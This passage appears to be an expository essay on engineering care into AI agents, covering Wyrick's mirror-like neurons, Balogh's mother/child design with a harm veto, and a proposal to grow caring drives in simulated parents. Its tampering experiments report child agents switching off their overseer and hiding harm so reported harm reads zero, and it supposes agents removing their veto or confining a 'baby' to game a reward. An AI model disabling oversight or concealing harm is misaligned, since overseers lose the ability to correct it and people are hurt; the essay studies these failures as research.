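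Wyrick measured how much each neuron's activation rose when Frog was in distress and how much it rose when Toad was, and took the smaller rise as the neuron's mirror score, so a neuron scores high only if it responds to both. In one network, a neuron's average activation rose from 0.003 to 0.039 when Toad was in distress and by slightly more when Frog was, so it scored 0.036. Another neuron responded strongly to Toad's distress but became less active when Frog was in distress, so its score was negative. Four of the 17 neurons in that network's first layer looked mirror-like.

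Wyrick followed the strongest connections forward and identified three pathways. The mirror-like neurons feed mainly into the first, which promotes leaping, the action that gets Frog off rough ground. Neurons that respond specifically to Toad's distress feed into the second, which promotes helping. The third combines both kinds of input and also promotes helping. Wyrick regards it as a functional version of empathy.

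A simpler explanation for the mirror-like neurons is that they respond to a 9 on the track, the number the game uses to mark either player as in distress. Such a neuron would respond to distress in either player without representing anything about self and other. It should respond even more when both players are in distress, as the four neurons did.

Wyrick also inferred the pathways only from the connection strengths and reports no ablations, so it isn't clear that removing the third pathway would stop Frog helping. The network was trained to copy labelled answers, so it had no reason of its own to help. In one training run that Wyrick plots, the mirror pattern peaked early and then weakened as the network got better at choosing the right action, so good play evidently didn't depend on a strong mirror pattern.

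A proposal called self-other overlap would deliberately encourage shared representations by training a model to process information about others more like information about itself. In Wyrick's network, however, the most mirror-like signal led to leaping, which protects Frog. A shared representation of distress doesn't determine whose distress the agent will act on, and the agent also has to tell itself and others apart to help the right one.

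### Care as a separate part by design

Balogh makes care a separate part from the start. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so in his design a mother network trains a child network and then leaves.

The child acts in a small simulated world where people ask for water, which may be clean or poisoned. It has two steps to serve each request. It can give the person the water, swap poisoned water for clean, or work on its own task for a reward. A fast version of the task earns slightly more but uses up the time left to serve the request.

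Three components control what the child does. The first is a vocabulary of harm that the child can't change. It gives a grade of 0 to poisoning someone, 0.2 to missing a deadline, and 1 to any result in which nobody is harmed.

The second is a measure of how acceptable each action is, learned only from what happens to the recipient. It takes into account what the child will still be able to do afterwards. Balogh keeps the child's own reward from influencing this measure, so a harmful action can't gradually come to be rated acceptable because it rewards the child.

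The third is a veto. The child may choose only among actions that score 0.5 or above on the measure. If there are none, it must take one with the highest score. Among the permitted actions, the child chooses whichever earns it the most.

Suppose someone has asked for water, the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

| Action | Grade for the immediate result | Grade including what follows | Permitted? |
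|---|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Doing the ordinary task first causes no immediate harm, but it leaves too little time to do anything except give poisoned water or miss the deadline. With an earlier version of the measure, which covered only immediate results, the child kept making this avoidable mistake in one of five runs.

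A penalty for harm would be simpler than a veto, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the child gets 3 points of thanks for serving someone and loses 100 for failing to, it will neglect the person whenever its own task is worth more than 103 points. Yoshida and Man's coupling has the same weakness, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite weight on the partner's hunger. Balogh proves that a penalty is reliable only if the agent's possible gain is limited and the penalty is large enough to offset it. Care and attack compete in much the same way in the mouse brain, and hunger can change which one prevails.

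### Why an agent doesn't learn care from its own reward

Balogh also proves that an agent will be indifferent to harm if neither its objective nor its inputs depend on what counts as harm to the recipient. The proof compares two worlds that work identically, except that a missed request counts as harmful in one and good in the other. The same agent starts in both and learns only from its own reward. That reward is the same in both worlds, so the agent's first learning step is the same too. Its behaviour and rewards therefore still match after that step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two copies never diverge.

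When Balogh inverted every harm label in the simulation, the child's learning did not change by a single bit. A child trained without the measure missed requests at a rate of 0.354 per step, even though it could sense that the person was thirsty. Yoshida and Man's observing agents failed for the same reason.

The proof is almost obvious once stated, but it shows that becoming clever enough doesn't guarantee that an agent will care. It doesn't apply to language models, because what they learn does depend on what happens to others. Their training text describes harm as bad, and people mark down harmful replies. Balogh acknowledges that care could arise from richer training of this kind.

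The proof also allows for care as a means to an end. For example, the child will serve people to get their thanks, but only until something else is more rewarding.

### How well the separate part works

In the main test, Balogh trained the measure until it was accurate enough to guarantee the right decisions, which took 16 updates, and then removed the mother. The child kept learning as it moved from a world with two people to one with four and the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, the lowest rate possible in that world.

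A later experiment allowed the network's internal representations to change as well. After each learning step, the program checked that the network could still make every required judgement by a safe margin. If it couldn't, the program shortened or rejected the step. Balogh then ran the resulting networks and a child that had no veto from 162 starting situations to compare them. The child without a veto caused avoidable harm in 144 of them, and the protected networks caused none.

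The measure meets the tests for a dedicated circuit more clearly than anything in a mouse or a language model, because Balogh designed it to. It serves only care, removing the protection causes harm, and the child can still do its own work when nobody needs anything. It also allows some ingenuity: in every run of an earlier test, the child worked out how to swap poisoned water without being shown.

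However, the rest of the child doesn't care about people. When Balogh removed the veto in that earlier test, three of the five children poisoned people even though their measures were correct. In the comparison from 162 starts, the child without a veto earned about three times as much for itself as the protected ones (68.67 against 22.73). A capable agent with those incentives would have good reason to remove the veto if it could. Hinton expects AI mothers to keep their instinct because they want people to live, but this child has no such wish. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would keep the mechanism, and his guarantees assume that the child can't tamper with it.

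In the first of two experiments on tampering, Balogh let the child switch off the mother during training. The child preferred to do so whenever the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. The task was worth 6 points, so the thanks would have needed to be worth about 4.9 to remove that preference. They were worth 3, and the children frequently switched her off.

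In the second, the child could hide what had happened to the person waiting. When its measure was trained on reports, the child hid what had happened on almost every step, so reported harm was zero while real harm was 22 times the unavoidable rate. When the measure was trained on the person's actual state, harm stayed at the unavoidable rate. The incentive to hide harm is the same as the incentive to cover a hungry partner's face, and it suggests that developers should be careful about training AI systems on users' satisfaction alone.

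### The limits of 27 roles

The guarantees depend on a complete description of every situation the child can meet. Balogh's world needs only 27 roles, each combining facts such as whether someone needs help, how much time is left and whether the water is safe. The roles don't include names, so the same 27 values work for two people or for 128. Balogh checked 144,646 combinations of situation and action, and the measure never permitted an unsafe action.

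This fails after small additions to the world. If two people ask for water at once and two steps remain, doing the ordinary task first leaves time to serve only one of them. The old roles describe only one request, so the delay counts as harmless. Limiting the water supply causes a similar failure, because the roles don't include how much water is left.

A language model would have to recognise the roles from ordinary messages. "I'm fine, just tired" could come from someone who is tired or from someone in danger, and no list of 27 roles would distinguish the two. Balogh leaves open whether large models form a suitable description internally. People would also have to write the vocabulary of harm, which is easy for poisoned water but much harder for advice about a marriage. The protection would preserve any mistakes in that vocabulary along with the correct judgements.

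### Growing a caring drive and then dissecting it

Designing care by hand requires knowing what to build in. Researchers could instead try to train simple agents to develop a caring drive, and learn from the result. The agents would first learn to survive in a varied simulated world. Each would then get a weaker companion, its "baby", and after that its reward would depend only on how long the baby lived.

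If some agents became good parents even in unfamiliar surroundings, researchers would search their networks for the units responsible. They could silence those units, see what else failed and try to redirect the drive to care towards a different recipient. They could also rerun any moment of an agent's life, which they can't do with a mouse. Eventually, they might rebuild the mechanism without the tendencies that evolution gave real parents, such as abandoning weak offspring when food is short.

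Rewarding the parent for the baby's survival is a weak point, because a baby can survive without faring well. An agent might shut the baby in a room and guard the only door, which would earn a high reward but would be a dreadful way to treat people. The reward also puts the baby's interests into the objective by hand, as Yoshida and Man's coupling does. The experiment could therefore show how a network implements care, but not that care arises unprompted.

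Researchers may also find less than the proposal assumes. Human parents could be born with fairly simple reactions, such as finding a baby's cry unpleasant and its smile rewarding, and the rest of their caring behaviour would come from culture and general intelligence. Byrnes's division of the brain into an innate steering subsystem and a learning subsystem fits this view. Dissecting an artificial parent might then reveal a few triggers connected to a general-purpose planner, and the triggers would be the easiest part to fool. People already satisfy some of their urge to nurture with pets, and a very capable AI might find or build something that triggers its drive to care more strongly than people do.

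Agents simple enough to study safely may be too simple to develop anything like a parent's concern for a child's long-term good. If this concern appears only in agents with roughly human abilities, the experiment will come too late to guide the design of the first such agents.

A decoy would be a good early test. Suppose a hungry baby is crying quietly and a loudspeaker across the room is playing the same cry much louder. An agent that has learned to stop the sound of crying will go to the loudspeaker, while one that keeps track of what the baby needs will go to the baby, and should do so even when the baby is too weak to cry. Researchers could then silence parts of the second agent's network until it behaved like the first, to find which parts are responsible for the difference.
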